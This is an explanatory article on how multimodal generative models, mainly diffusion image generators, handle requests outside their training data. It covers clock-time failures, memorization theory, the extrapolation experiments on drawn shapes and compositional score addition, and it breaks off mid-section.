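# Out-of-distribution generalization in multimodal generative models

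## What it means for a request to lie outside the training data

Multimodal generative models produce images, video, audio or text from a condition, which is the input a user supplies, such as a sentence, photograph, recording or number. They learn from a large collection of examples, each of which pairs a condition with an output. Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability to produce a correct output for a condition that was absent or rare in that collection. Today's models can do this for some kinds of unfamiliar condition but not others, and they can fail even on quite ordinary requests.

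Text-to-image models often fail to draw clocks showing a requested time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models for pictures of three identical clocks set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the 180 images. In 21%, all three showed 10:10, the time watch advertisements have used for decades. When the prompt named no time, 69% of the images had every clock at 10:10. Results varied widely by model, with two of the twenty drawing every requested time and three setting every dial to 10:10 regardless of the prompt. Cazzaniga, an independent researcher, used AI systems to read nearly all the dials and has not yet had people check a sample of the readings on which those systems agreed. The study also did not test why models favor 10:10, though advertising photographs in the training data are an obvious possible cause.

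Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, got a starker result from four older models, which placed both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time on fewer than 1% of the clocks. They describe the typical failure as a plausible image of the right object with the wrong value. Ten past ten is a default, the output a model typically produces when it does not follow an unusual request.

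### How the models generate

Each of these models, whatever its medium, estimates p(x | c), the probability of an output x given a condition c, and generates an output by drawing a sample from that estimate. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) counts six kinds of output that models produce from text: text, images, music, video, human motion and three-dimensional objects. The model families differ mainly in how they draw the sample.

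Diffusion models, the usual choice for images and video, remove noise step by step. Training takes real images, adds random noise at levels from barely visible to overwhelming, and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the condition. Such a prediction amounts to an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. If the noisy image x is a clean image plus σε, where ε is standard random noise and σ its size, then

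s(x, c) = ∇ₓ log p_σ(x | c) = −E[ε | x, c] / σ

The score gives the direction in which a small change makes the noisy image more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, set by a number called the seed, and follows the score for a few dozen to a few hundred steps as the noise level falls. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes coarse structure as appearing first and fine detail later.

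Most image generators of this kind also use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the condition. At each step the network makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) gives the usual formula:

ŝ(x, c) = s(x) + ω [s(x, c) − s(x)]

With ω = 1, this is the plain conditional score. The four models that Güzelant and colleagues tested ran at guidance scales between 3.5 and 7.5. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals the gradient of log p(c | x), so guidance pushes the image towards images from which the condition is easy to infer. This helps only where the model has learned what the condition looks like. If the two predictions are nearly the same for an unfamiliar condition, guidance has little difference to amplify.

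Autoregressive models build the output piece by piece. They represent it as a sequence of tokens, such as fragments of words or codes for patches of an image, and predict each token from the condition and the tokens before it:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

Multimodal language models take images or other media as input and write text. Unified models learn both to interpret images and to generate them, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them into three designs. Some predict image tokens the same way they predict words. Others use a single network for text and images but generate the image by diffusion. In the third design, a vision-language model reads the prompt and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model, so an unfamiliar request can go wrong either when the first model interprets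 the prompt or when the second generates the image.

### Support, rarity and shift

Training examples come from a joint distribution p(c, x) over conditions c and outputs x, called the training distribution. Its support is the set of pairs with non-zero probability. A request is strictly out of distribution when it falls outside the support, and loosely so when it is so rare that the training data contains almost no examples of it.

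Training minimises the average error over the examples, so a condition with zero probability has no effect on that average, whether the model's output for it would be right or wrong. The output therefore depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned elsewhere. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model ten times on the same images of rotated arrows, changing only the random choices in training. The ten versions agreed inside the trained range of angles but disagreed outside it.

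Low probability is a milder problem than zero probability, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a kind of request has probability p, a training set of N independent examples contains an average of Np such requests. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Np). A request with a probability of one in a billion will be missing from about 37% of training sets of a billion examples and will appear once or a few times in the rest. Ten billion examples from the same source would contain about ten of the rare request but still none of a request with zero probability. Nobody can list the support of web data, meaning everything with nonzero probability, and how much lies outside it is an open question.

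Rarity also partly explains defaults. A prompt that makes up a millionth of the training data contributes about a millionth of the average error, so a model that returns the usual picture for it barely raises that average during training.

A request can differ from the training data in its condition c or in the output x that the condition calls for. Since p(c, x) = p(c) p(x | c), either factor can change. When only p(c) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, users make requests that training lacked, but the right output for each request stays the same. If training included circles only up to a radius of 20 pixels, a request for a radius of 25 still has a definite correct output, and a model that had learned the rule connecting numbers to circles would draw it. When p(x | c) changes, the same condition needs a different output. American captions pair "football" with an oval ball,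 but a British user who types the word wants a round one. A model that learned the American pairing perfectly would draw the wrong ball every time, and only new information, in the prompt or in further training, can help. The clocks are a case of covariate shift, because 2:35 means the same position of the hands in an advertisement and on a kitchen wall. The training data probably lack pictures of that position with captions that state the time.

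### A grid with two factors

To identify exactly what is new in a request, we need to know the support of the training data. Sethi and colleagues built data with a known support for their Visual Generative Lab, a framework in which scripts draw simple shapes on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas from explicit values of size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. The model is conditioned on the list of these values.

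The training images show circles whose radii are whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. If only size changes, a request for radius 12.5 tests interpolation, which is generating for an unseen value between trained values. A request for radius 25 tests extrapolation, which is generating for a value beyond the trained range. Both radii are strictly outside the support of the training distribution, because they had zero probability in training, but only 12.5 has trained values on both sides.

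Now let the circles move as well. Suppose the sixteen radii can combine with five horizontal positions, at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 pixels from the centre. That makes 80 possible pairs. If the training images show 60 of them, the coverage, or share of possible combinations that appears in the training data, is 75%. Sethi and colleagues sort the requests on such a grid into four categories:

| Category | Example request | Relation to the training data |
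|---|---|---|
| A | radius 12 at position 0 | a trained pair |
| B | radius 12 at position 5 | both values trained, this pair missing |
| C | radius 25 at position 0, or radius 12 at position 15 | one value beyond its trained range |
| D | radius 3 at position 15 | both values beyond their trained ranges |

The actual grid in their experiment is coarser. Training uses even-numbered radii from 6 to 14 pixels, with 16 and 18 kept for testing. The positions form a five-by-five array whose right-hand column appears only in tests. They also made sure that every trained value occurs in at least one trained pair, since otherwise a test of an unseen pair would be a test of an unseen value.

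Category B covers compositional generalization, which means generating a combination never seen in training from concepts that were each seen. Sethi and colleagues also call this interpolation, which is a little confusing because it requires something different from the model than radius 12.5 does. A model can easily draw the missing pair if it has learned size and position as separate factors, but not if it has in effect stored 60 whole pictures.

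Requests in category C are difficult because the training data fit more than one rule. "Draw a disk of the requested radius" and "draw a disk of the requested radius, but never above 20" fit every training image equally well, but give different results for a radius of 25. A model that follows the second rule returns the nearest trained value. This fallback varies with the request, unlike a default such as 10:10, which is much the same for every request.

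### Judging a generated output

In classification, each input usually has one right label, and scoring means comparing the model's label with it, but many different pictures can correctly satisfy the same request. A clock at 2:35 can have any face, hang on any wall and stand in any light, so comparing the output with a reference photograph is no use. The tester has to extract the requested property from the output and check only that. This is easy with plain disks. Sethi and colleagues separate the disk from the background, compute its radius from its area A as √(A/π), and pass the image if the area it shares with the correct disk is at least 90% of the area the two cover together.

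Measuring photorealistic output introduces its own errors. Güzelant and colleagues ran three automatic clock readers on the same 960 images from a model they had trained specifically for the task. The measured share of correct clocks was 72%, 63% or 78%, depending on the reader.

A model can also score points by accident when its output doesn't depend on the request. The same researchers prompted the four pretrained models for a stated fraction of a round object, such as a quarter of a pizza. About 20% of the results came within 0.10 of the target, but the correlation between requested and drawn fractions was practically zero. An image of a whole pizza, for example, counts as a match whenever the request is for nearly a whole pizza.

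General measures of image quality don't help here. The commonly used Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones, so a generator that drew attractive clocks at 10:10 for every prompt could score well. Han and colleagues treat the generator's omission of what the prompt requested and the evaluator's failure to detect that omission as separate problems, and each needs its own test.

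### Neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution detection has a different aim from out-of-distribution generalization, despite the similar name. A detector only identifies whether an input is unusual. A perfect detector attached to an image generator would flag the request for a clock showing 2:35, but it would not change where the generator draws the hands.

Adversarial robustness concerns an opponent who searches for inputs on which the model fails, often ones that differ only slightly from normal inputs. The clock prompts, by contrast, are plain requests that a user might make in good faith, and the failures follow a predictable pattern.

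A model can also produce something new without leaving the training distribution. Given a prompt much like thousands of training captions, a different random seed produces another picture of a dog on a beach, with pixels that match no training image. The concern in that setting is whether the model has memorised its training images and reproduces them. A model that doesn't copy can still fail on requests outside the training distribution, for example by drawing every clock at ten past ten even when the prompt specifies another time.

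### Two hard cases

Some prompts use common words to describe something unheard-of. *Replace in Translation* (2025) includes the example "a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon". Each word lies well inside the support, but the whole prompt is a category B request with several factors instead of two, and the combination is rare or absent in the training data. Whether the prompt counts as outside the training data therefore depends on which factors one chooses. The useful factors are those the model has learned to vary separately. The prompt is a modest recombination for a model that can change the rider without changing the horse, but it is quite new for a model that has learned a man on a horse as one unit.

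Other improbable prompts contradict the training data instead of merely being absent from them. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested both kinds, using a model judge (a multimodal language model that scores whether an image matches its prompt). On 113 rare pairs of concepts, ten open-source models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on pairs that commonly occur together. They also wrote prompts that change a law of nature or society and describe the visible result. The same ten models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 on these, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 on the ordinary version of each scene. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because the test items differ and the scoring for the altered scenes assigns zero whenever the model fails the ordinary version. Even so, the gap is wide enough to justify treating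 requests that are missing from the training data separately from requests that contradict them.

The opposite case is a request for something familiar in an unfamiliar form, such as a prompt for a picture of a dog written in Faroese. The training data contains plenty of dog pictures, and the right picture does not depend on the language, so only the condition has shifted. A prompt can be out of distribution for one part of a system but not for another, and whether this shift causes a failure depends largely on the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator. If the encoder places the Faroese word close to "dog", the generator receives a condition like those it saw in training. If it does not, the request lands far from every training example, even though dogs are among the most common subjects in the data.

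An experiment by Sethi and colleagues shows how much the encoding can matter, although it concerns numbers, not languages. They replaced the numeric radius in the condition with a sentence stating it, and passed the sentence through CLIP, an encoder already trained to match images with captions. Accuracy on the trained radii stayed at 100%, but on radii between them it fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. For angles of rotation between the trained ones, it fell from 100% to 60.9%. These are single training runs with one fairly small encoder, but they show that whether a value lies between two trained values depends partly on how it is represented. The number 12.5 lies between 12 and 13, but the encoder's output for a sentence stating 12.5 may not lie between its outputs for the other two.

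## New images inside the trained range and values beyond it

A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly would reproduce only its training images. Real models trained on enough data produce images that match no training example. Researchers have several explanations for this difference, but nearly all concern output that resembles the training data. Fewer experiments test values beyond the trained range, and their results are less clear.

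### Why a perfect denoiser would copy

Suppose the training set consists of n images, a₁ to aₙ. Predicting the noise in an image amounts to predicting the clean image underneath, and training penalises the squared error. For an image x with noise of size σ, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is a weighted average of the training images:

D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) aᵢ, where wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

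Each weight wᵢ is the probability that x was made by adding noise to aᵢ. The score equals (D(x) − x) / σ², so each generation step moves x towards the average D(x).

When the noise is strong, the weights are nearly equal and the average is a blur of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the nearest image dominates the average. If the squared distances from x to two training images are 100 and 102, the nearer one has 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, about 55 times at σ = 0.5, and e¹⁰⁰ times at σ = 0.1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that moving x closer to one image raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. Generation therefore ends with a copy of a training image. Adding data is not a practical way to prevent this, because Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why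 Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the number of training images would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the model also takes a condition, the sum includes only the training images with that condition. A perfect model asked for a circle of radius 12 would copy one of its radius-12 training circles. If no training circle had a radius of 25, the sum for that radius has no terms and the formula gives no result. Generating new images inside the range and correct images outside it both depend on properties of the network and its training that the formula leaves out.

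### Denoisers that suit photographs

Diffusion models do copy their training images when the training set is small. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained U-Nets on between 1 and 100,000 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. U-Nets are convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again. With up to 100 faces, the networks reproduced their training images. With 1,000, they generated near-copies that were distorted in places. With 100,000, the denoising error was the same on training faces and unseen ones.

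They then trained two networks on sets of 100,000 faces with no image in common and started both from the same noise. The networks produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble any face in either set. At that size, the learned score no longer depended on which faces were in the training set.

A hundred thousand images is far too few to pin down an arbitrary distribution over pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, so the networks must come with restrictions that happen to suit photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for them by examining how the denoiser responds to small changes in its input. Around any noisy image x, its output takes the form

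D(x) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨x, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The network splits the image into patterns eₖ, shrinks each by a factor λₖ, and adds them back together. Both the patterns and the factors depend on x. In the face networks, the patterns were waves that run along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. A photograph is concentrated in a few of these patterns, while noise is spread evenly over all of them, so discarding the weak ones removes mostly noise.

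The preference for these waves persists even when other patterns would suit the data better. Denoising images of a disk that varies only in horizontal position, vertical position, size and two brightness levels takes just five patterns when the noise is low. A network trained on 100,000 such images found those five but also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, so it left in noise that it should have removed. Results were also much worse for faces whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way than for ordinary faces.

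It is unclear how far this applies to newer image generators. Many of them use transformers, in which attention lets every patch of the image draw on every other. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found support for the wave account in convolutional networks, but the diffusion transformer did not appear to favour such patterns.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as agreement between networks trained on different samples from the same distribution. That definition does not cover conditions absent from the distribution, and networks can stop agreeing under such conditions, as the ten arrow models of Sethi and colleagues did.

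### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli start from two limits that convolution imposes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. It is therefore local, which means that its output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel, and translation equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. (Padding at the image border weakens the second property.)

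Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these limits. It has the same form as D(x), except that each pixel has its own set of weights, which come from comparing the patch around it with every patch of that size in the training images, regardless of position. Distant pixels can therefore take their values from different training images, producing a mosaic that no training image contains. In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the unrestricted formula can generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the new denoiser can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

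The theory, unusually, predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli fed the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, after fitting one quantity, the patch size at each noise level. On four sets of small images, the median r² between prediction and output was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network, where 1 is a perfect match. Their measurements also explain a familiar defect, clothing with an extra sleeve or leg. Late in generation, the patches shrink to less than about five pixels across, so two sides of a garment can each develop a leg independently.

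Attention breaks the assumption of locality, but the same formula still reached a median r² of 0.77 for a public U-Net with attention layers, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole images. The network often produced a coherent object where the formula produced a jumble with similar colours and outlines. Narrowing the attention windows of a pretrained transformer does not restore strict locality, because context can still travel through successive layers, as *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

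Under the theory, every pixel of a finished mosaic equals the central pixel of some training patch, so a colour that no training image contains can never appear. A trained shape can appear in a new place, because the patches can move. But the formula contains no condition, so it does not determine whether requesting a circle at a given untrained position would produce one there. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) extends locality to conditions, mainly to explain scenes with more objects than the training scenes had, a case that belongs with unseen combinations.

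### Copying takes time

Bonnaire and colleagues give an explanation that depends on when training stops. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces and checked its output throughout training. They counted an image as copied if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the model produces good new images, and this period lengthens in proportion to the number of training images. Above a certain set size, which depends on the network, copying never starts because the network lacks the capacity for it.

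Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the later start of copying with larger training sets to the shape of the function that the network has to fit. At low noise, the score that leads to copies consists of a smooth part, close to the score of the true distribution, and a jagged part specific to the training set. Neural networks fit smooth functions first, and a larger set makes the jagged part slower to learn. A simplified network that they could analyse mathematically showed the same two stages. They also ruled out the possibility that copying started later because each image was shown less often. When they used the whole set at every step, each image came up equally often regardless of the set's size, and copying still started later for larger sets.

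The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on networks of at most 16 million parameters. Most diffusion models are trained with the Adam optimiser. Both stages also appeared with Adam on synthetic data, but after far fewer steps.

If the network's output varies smoothly with the requested radius, a circle just outside the trained range should look like a continuation of the circles just inside it. We cannot infer from smoothness alone, or from stopping the training early, how far beyond the range the continuation stays correct.

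### The architecture has to fit the data

Two of these accounts emphasize a single cause, but Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in a reply, *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, that no single cause is enough. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same seeds. With three pooling layers, which shrink the image, the network produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four, it produced mostly copies of the training faces, and with two, the faces were heavily distorted. With three layers but fewer channels, the faces were less sharp, and when the image border was treated differently, features appeared without regard to where they belonged.

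The training data was the same in every case, so its statistics cannot explain these differences. Locality cannot explain all of them either, because the networks that produced blurred and misplaced faces had the same field of view as the standard one. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the restrictions of its architecture match the distribution it has to learn. They also prove what some simple architectures generate. For example, a linear denoiser always generates a bell-shaped distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, so two very different datasets with the same mean and covariance yield the same output.

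Their face experiments consist of sample images and do not measure how often each variant copies. Training time could also be part of the explanation, if an extra pooling layer only makes the network start copying earlier in training. Still, the comparison makes a single cause seem unlikely. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts the patch formula as nearly exact for convolutional networks but still considers a universal theory an open question.

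### Values beyond the trained range

None of these accounts quantifies how far a model can go beyond its training conditions. The Visual Generative Lab, the framework of drawn shapes introduced earlier, was built to measure this. For each of four properties, Sethi and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer with 22 million parameters on 10,000 images, with the requested value as a numeric input. They did three training runs per property, or ten for rotation, and generated 20 images for each test value in each run. The models scored 100% on the trained values of all four properties.

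| Property | Trained values | Values beyond the range | Correct between trained values | Correct beyond the range | Score for drawing the nearest trained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 96.8% | 51.5% (± 7.5) | 7.1% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside that square | 97.4% | 29.7% (± 16.8) | 0% |
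| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining 90° | 100% | 68.0% (± 28.9) | 11.2% |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | not applicable | 52.5% (± 34.5) | 0% |

The ranges in brackets are standard deviations between training runs. A position counts as correct if it is within 2 pixels of the requested position, and a rotation if it is within 5 degrees of the requested angle. A count must match the request exactly.

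The last column gives the score of a simple rule that always draws the closest trained value without error. The models beat this rule on every property, so they do more than repeat the edge of the range. For size, they came closer than the rule to the requested value at every radius outside the range except 1.

The same rule shows that some of the interpolation scores mean little. Trained angles are one degree apart, so the angle halfway between two of them is half a degree from each, and the rule passes every interpolation test for rotation. It also scores 100% for position but about 70% for size, so only the models' size scores are good evidence that they can fill in missing values. Sethi and colleagues provided better evidence for rotation by training models on angles 30 degrees apart. The midpoints were then 15 degrees from the nearest trained angles, yet three such models had mean errors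 of 2.6, 3.1 and 10.6 degrees.

The models could draw circles only a few pixels larger than those in the trained range. All three runs succeeded at a radius of 24 on at least half of their attempts, two did so at 25, one at 26, and none at 27. Larger circles came out almost square. The limit changed with the trained range, since a model trained on radii from 11 to 26 still succeeded at 32, while one trained on 9 to 16 stopped at 18.

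The model placed the circle correctly 49% of the time when the requested position was 4.6 pixels outside the trained square, and 11% of the time at 5.8 pixels. In the failures, the circle usually landed just outside the square, short of the requested position, sometimes with a stray fragment or a second circle.

The count models needed three times as much training as the others to get their trained counts right. In one run, accuracy on those counts rose from 14% to 100% between 30,000 and 200,000 steps while the training loss hardly changed. A wrong number of circles evidently adds very little to the average error, which somewhat supports treating loss as a poor guide to whether a model follows its condition. Outside the trained range, one of the three runs failed on every count except zero. The run that Sethi and colleagues illustrate was usually right on 1, 8 and 9 but drew one to three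 circles when asked for none.

For rotation, hardly any of the ten runs scored close to the 68.0% average. Four had mean errors below 2 degrees and passed almost everywhere. Three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and the other three failed near 0°, where at least one drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. Performance inside the trained range did not predict these differences, since all ten runs scored 100% there with almost the same mean error.

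The tests for size and count use values farther outside the trained range than the tests for rotation and position, so the four extrapolation scores do not show which properties are harder. Sethi and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each value's distance outside the range by the width of the range. For values outside the range by up to one sixth of its width, size was correct in 100% of cases, rotation in 68.0%, and position in 29.7%. Count has no test value that close.

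### Why a periodic encoding helps rotation

The rotation models receive an angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). This encoding is periodic, so 0° and 360° give the same pair, and 359° and 1° give nearly the same pair. The untrained angles, those below 45° and above 315°, therefore form a single 90° gap with trained angles on both sides, and no requested angle is more than 45° from a trained one. If the input were the plain number of degrees, the untrained angles would lie at opposite ends of the scale, with training data on only one side of each group.

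The encoding removes only part of the problem. At 0° the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1. The sine is well within the trained values, but the largest cosine in training was about 0.71, at 45° and 315°. The model therefore has to interpolate on one input and extrapolate on the other, and 0° is the hardest case because its cosine is farthest beyond the trained values. This fits the breakdown near 0° in three of the ten runs, but it does not explain why the other seven did not break down there.

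Two other encodings, both standard in transformers for marking positions in a sequence, did much worse. Rotation accuracy beyond the range dropped to 26.6% with a sinusoidal encoding and 38.1% with a rotary one. The default encoding for size, a learned linear function of the radius, scored 51.5%, compared with 7.1% for the sinusoidal encoding and 9.9% for the rotary one. The sinusoidal encoding turns the radius into many waves of different frequencies. When Sethi and colleagues plotted the encoded radii in three dimensions, the linear version followed a nearly straight path and the sinusoidal one a long, winding path. A network can more easily continue a straight path past its last trained point, though the plots only illustrate this idea and don't prove it.

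### Other design choices

Changes elsewhere in the model often helped one property and hurt another. The table gives accuracy beyond the trained range.

| Model | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Condition adjusts every layer (AdaLN) | 31.0% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Works on a compressed image | 7.1% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
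| 306 million parameters | 44.5% | 42.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |

The default model works on pixels. Many image generators instead work in a latent space, a compressed code from which a separate network reconstructs the picture. The scores in the latent row are low partly because the compressed image has only 16 pieces, compared with 1,024 for pixels. With 64 pieces, the size score rose to 36.1%, but the rotation score stayed at 18.5%. On larger, 128-by-128-pixel images, the latent model matched the pixel models on size and position but still did badly on rotation. Each of these extra latent results comes from a single run.

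A U-Net of the same size as the default scored 79.6% on count but only 21.2% on size and 11.2% on rotation, where it matched the nearest-value rule. Convolution therefore gives no general advantage beyond the trained range, although most explanations of new images inside it concern convolutional networks.

Increasing the number of parameters fourteenfold raised the average for position and count but made no difference for size or rotation. The gains are less convincing given the variation between runs, since the large model's standard deviation was about 20 percentage points for both position and count.

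More images of the same values did not help either. Sethi and colleagues compared 10,000 with 80,000 images at about the same number of training steps, using a narrower set of test values. Accuracy on size rose from 77.6% to 80.4% and accuracy on rotation fell from 81.2% to 64.2%, but both changes are within the noise. Training on more distinct values did help. Within 10 degrees of the trained range, models trained on every degree got 99.2% of angles right on average, compared with 70.5% for a model trained on every thirtieth degree.

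In one test on size, increasing the guidance scale to 4 raised the upper limit slightly, from a radius of 22 to 24, but at scales of 10 and above, fewer than 10% of the images beyond the trained range were correct. A model trained without preparation for guidance still did better than this one did at any guidance scale.

Across these variants, accuracy between trained values correlated only weakly with accuracy beyond them, for both size and position. A developer who tests only inside the trained range would therefore learn little about the model's accuracy outside it.

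### Eight pretrained models

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models with plain requests for red shapes on a white background. The prompts asked for 1 to 10 circles, a circle in one of nine grid cells, a circle with a diameter between 10% and 90% of the frame's width, or an arrow in one of eight compass directions. A circle's size counted as correct if it was within 25% of the requested diameter, and an arrow counted as correct if it was within 22.5 degrees of the requested direction.

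None of the eight models followed the requested size. Each scored at or below chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the requests among the finished images. The measured diameter grew by only 0.013 to 0.076 percentage points for each extra point requested. Even at 0.076, going from the smallest request to the largest would widen the circle by only about 6% of the frame. Two models scored 16.7%, which is what a model would get by always drawing one size that fits one of the six requests.

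The newer models did better than the older ones on other properties. FLUX.2 klein, released in 2026, put 89.4% of its circles in the right cell and pointed 74.4% of its arrows correctly. Three older models, PixArt-α, PixArt-Σ and HunyuanDiT, placed 11.1% of their circles correctly, which is one in nine, the score a model would get by always using the same cell. FLUX.2 klein also had the best result on count, at 58%.

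These results resemble the small models' failures but may have a different cause. A tester who does not control the training data cannot tell whether it contained no circles 70% as wide as the frame, or thousands of them with captions that gave no measurements. In the second case, the images lie inside the support of the training data, but the model has had no chance to connect them with the words. The text encoder may also be responsible. When Sethi and colleagues specified the radius in a sentence for one of their own models, its accuracy beyond the trained range fell to zero.

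Results from small models trained on drawn shapes also may not apply to large models. Their training images showed one plain object or a few identical circles, and the models received exact numbers that users seldom supply. Some of the findings hold under modest changes. With textured backgrounds and shading, performance on size remained limited beyond the trained range, at 56.9% compared with 77.3% on plain images. Performance on rotation rose from 66.0% to 86.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial image generator with a training set whose contents are fully known, so the improvement from PixArt-α to FLUX.2 klein could come from better extrapolation or from captions that more often state where things are.

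## Unseen combinations of familiar concepts

A model trained on red objects and triangles, but never on a red triangle, can generate one if it has learned colour and shape as separate factors. Whether diffusion models learn such factors depends on the concepts, which combinations appear in the training data, and how the model is conditioned.

### When scores add

Let a and b be two conditions, such as "red" and "triangle". Suppose they are independent given the image, so that anyone who already sees the image learns nothing about b from being told a:

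p(a, b | x) = p(a | x) p(b | x)

By Bayes' rule, p(x | a, b) = p(a, b | x) p(x) / p(a, b). Now put the product into this expression, replace p(a | x) with p(x | a) p(a) / p(x), and do the same for b. The result is

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) p(x | b) / p(x)

where the sign ∝ leaves out factors that do not depend on x. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes those factors:

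s(x, a, b) = s(x, a) + s(x, b) − s(x)

A model with accurate scores for "red" alone, "triangle" alone and no condition could therefore get the score for a red triangle by arithmetic.

Suppose a collection has two pictures, a mountain and a beach, which appear equally often with varying captions. Among captions containing "snow", 80% belong to the mountain and 20% to the beach, and the same is true of "winter". If the two words occur independently within each picture's captions, the formula gives the mountain a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 and the beach a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08. A caption with both words then belongs to the mountain with probability 1.28 / 1.36, or 94%, which is correct. If the caption writers instead always use the two words together, the second word adds no information, so the correct probability stays at 80%, but the formula still gives 94%.

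A clean picture shows both colour and shape, so these two pass the independence test even if they are strongly correlated in the training data. The correlation matters again once the picture is noisy. If most blue training objects are circles, a noisy image that looks blue probably shows a circle. The two conditions are no longer independent given the noisy image, so the sum is only approximately the right score.

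### Reaching combinations with zero probability

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) points out a more basic limit, which is that the formula gives zero wherever p(x | a) or p(x | b) is zero. In the paper's example, every training image contains a single object, so no image with an object in the lower left also has one in the upper right. The formula therefore gives zero probability to every two-object image, even though the user wants a two-object image. It can account for combinations that are rare in training, but not for those strictly outside the support.

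Bradley and colleagues therefore study a different sum. It starts from the score s₀ of an empty background scene and adds whatever each condition changes:

s₀(x) + Σⱼ [s(x, cⱼ) − s₀(x)]

Adding together the changes that separate conditions make to the score works if each condition changes its own part of the image and leaves the rest distributed like the background. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and in the empty scene the brightness of each independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then the mean minus x, so s₀(x) = (0, 0) − x. An object on the left moves the mean to (3, 0), and an object on the right moves it to (0, 4). Adding both changes to s₀ gives (3, 4) − x, which is the score for an image with both objects, even though no training image had both.

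Now suppose the right-hand object also covers the left pixel, so that its mean is (2, 4). The sum becomes (5, 4) − x. If one object hides the other, the left pixel should be near 3 or 2, not 5.

Their experiments used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects. With an empty background, the sum placed several objects correctly, but the results got worse as more were added. With the distribution of all single-object images as the background, as the first formula prescribes, attempts to combine many objects often produced none.

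Objects can overlap in colour channels as well as in pixels. In these scenes, yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. They combined well with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel resembles the background's, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones.

### Local scores inside one model

An ordinary image generator receives the whole condition at once and adds no scores explicitly. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley examined when a single network learns to behave as though it did. The central idea is a local conditional score, whose value at pixel i depends only on a set Nᵢ of pixels and a set Lᵢ of conditions:

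s(x, c)ᵢ = ∂ log p(x[Nᵢ] | c[Lᵢ]) / ∂xᵢ

Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula restricts the pixels in this way, and Bradley's definition also restricts the conditions. In practice both sets are often small neighbourhoods, but the definition only requires them to exclude most pixels and conditions.

Bradley proves that a particular local score is equivalent to a particular kind of composition, in which each condition cⱼ controls its own set of pixels Mⱼ and the sets do not overlap:

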